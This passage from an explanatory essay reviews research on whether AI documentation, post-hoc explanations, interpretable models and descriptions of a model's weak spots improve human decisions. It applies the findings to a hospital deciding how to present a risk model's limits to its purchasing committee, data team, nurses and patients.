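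In *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (2024), Amy Winecoff and Miranda Bogen of the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI and 22 studies of how people used them. The proposals were meant to inform people about a system's risks and uses, help teams work together, make developers think about ethics, and encourage good practice. Only the first of these clearly depends on an outside reader, so ONC's search for a doctor who had opened a card would have missed most of the other benefits.

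The studies were less encouraging than the proposals. Winecoff and Bogen found that developers often had too little time or reward for documentation, that it fitted badly into their normal work, and that teams communicated poorly. People who identified an ethical problem might lack the power to act on it. The hospital's arrangement probably has the same weakness. Its data team might read that explanations fail for surgical patients but lack the authority to make the nurses go back to the points table.

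### Whether explanations do any better

Rejecting documentation for lack of evidence would be unfair unless explanations are held to the same standard. Researchers can show people a prediction with or without an explanation and count the right answers, so they have tested explanations far more often than documentation, and with better measures, but the results are not very good.

The most relevant experiment for the hospital is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure and asked whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw AI predictions for six of the patients, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia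 in anyone over 80. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray behind each prediction.

| What clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses (per cent) |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73 |
| Accurate model | 76 |
| Accurate model with explanation | 77 |
| Biased model | 62 |
| Biased model with explanation | 64 |

The accurate model helped a little, but the biased model did much more harm. Explanations should be most useful when the model is biased, because a doctor who sees that the software relied on the wrong part of the picture can ignore it. But the explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and even that gain could easily have been chance. The doctors were responding to written cases in an online survey, and they might be more careful, or more hurried, with real patients.

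In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues found a similar problem outside medicine. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered law-school entrance questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's answers improved their performance, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

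This problem might be specific to post-hoc explanations, in which case an inherently interpretable model should do better. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues tested that in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about the flat. Some saw the formula, while others saw only the price it produced. For a given number of facts, both groups got the same predictions.

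People who saw the short formula were better at predicting its output, but they weren't more inclined to follow it when that would have helped them. When the formula made a large mistake, for instance over a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, they were worse at correcting it. The researchers thought the extra detail had probably overloaded them.

This result counts against Rudin's claim that people can catch a model's errors if they can read the model, but it doesn't refute it. Rudin's best examples involve developers and trained staff who study a model for weeks, while these participants spent a few minutes pricing flats. Still, the hospital shouldn't assume that a nurse will notice a bad score just because she can add up the points.

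*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Max Schemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of earlier experiments. People did better with an AI that explained itself than they did alone, but not detectably better than with an AI that only gave its prediction, so the help seems to have come mainly from the prediction.

These experiments measure whether a person makes a more accurate decision, not whether CK could have used a true explanation to dispute the refusal of her phone contract. An explanation could be worth having for such a dispute even if it never improved a lender's accuracy.

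### Telling people where a model fails

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), by Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, tested descriptions of how well an AI performed on particular kinds of case, which fall between an explanation and a model card. In the experiment, 225 participants had to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds with an AI's help. The researchers told some of them, in effect, that the AI was unreliable for one sort of review or bird.

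These descriptions could make people more accurate. They helped participants recognise the AI's mistakes and rely on it more when that was justified. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that stating limits helps, because a good model card contains this kind of information, such as that the network's explanations are reliable for medical patients but unreliable for surgical ones.

The descriptions were short, though, and participants got them while doing the task. If the same sentence were on page 6 of a document from her training, a nurse would need to have read it and still remember it. The study also had only 225 participants across three tasks, none of them medical, so it can't be compared directly with the trial of 457 clinicians. To settle the question, researchers could repeat that trial with an extra group who see no highlighted X-ray but get a one-line warning that the model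 diagnoses pneumonia too often in patients over 80.

Doctors do seem to want this kind of information. For *"Hello AI"* (2019), Carrie Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they used an AI that assessed prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for a particular result, the pathologists wanted to know the AI's general strengths and weaknesses and what its developers had designed it to do. That supports ONC's original belief that clinicians would value the facts on a card. It also fits the companies' complaint that clinicians don't read the cards during care, since the pathologists wanted the information when they were first introduced to the tool, and doctors treating patients have usually been introduced to it long before.

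### A document for each reader

Winecoff and Bogen treat the right level of detail as a decision for the organisation, and it depends mostly on who will read the document and how they can act on it. HTI-1 set one list of 31 facts for all readers, but at the hospital, the purchasing committee, data team, nurses and patients all make different decisions.

The purchasing committee reads the card once, before signing. It needs results for each group of patients next to those of the best points table, and the vendor's list of what nobody has tested. Its eight members have an afternoon set aside, so they can read several pages and ask the vendor about the gaps. The data team needs the same results in enough detail to repeat the tests every quarter, and it needs to know how the vendor chose its 10,000 past admissions.

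A nurse with 20 calls to make can't use any of that. She needs the words "no reliable explanation" on the screen beside the name of each patient they apply to, as the vendor promises in its entry, and perhaps ten minutes on the network's weaknesses in her initial training. The experiments with explanations are also a reason to test the screen with nurses before installing it. If they accept a wrong score more readily when three reasons appear beside it, the hospital should show the warning without the reasons.

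The patient needs different information, which she can act on without knowing what a surrogate is. A leaflet could tell the 78-year-old woman that software helps decide who gets a follow-up call, that it is sometimes wrong, and whom to ring if she feels ill and nobody has called.

Four documents are harder to keep up to date than a single card. When the vendor releases version 2.4, someone has to change all of them, and people are most likely to forget the leaflet. The vendor could reduce this risk by keeping the test results in one file and using it to produce the card, the data team's report and the screen warnings. The hospital would then have to check only the training session and the leaflet by hand.
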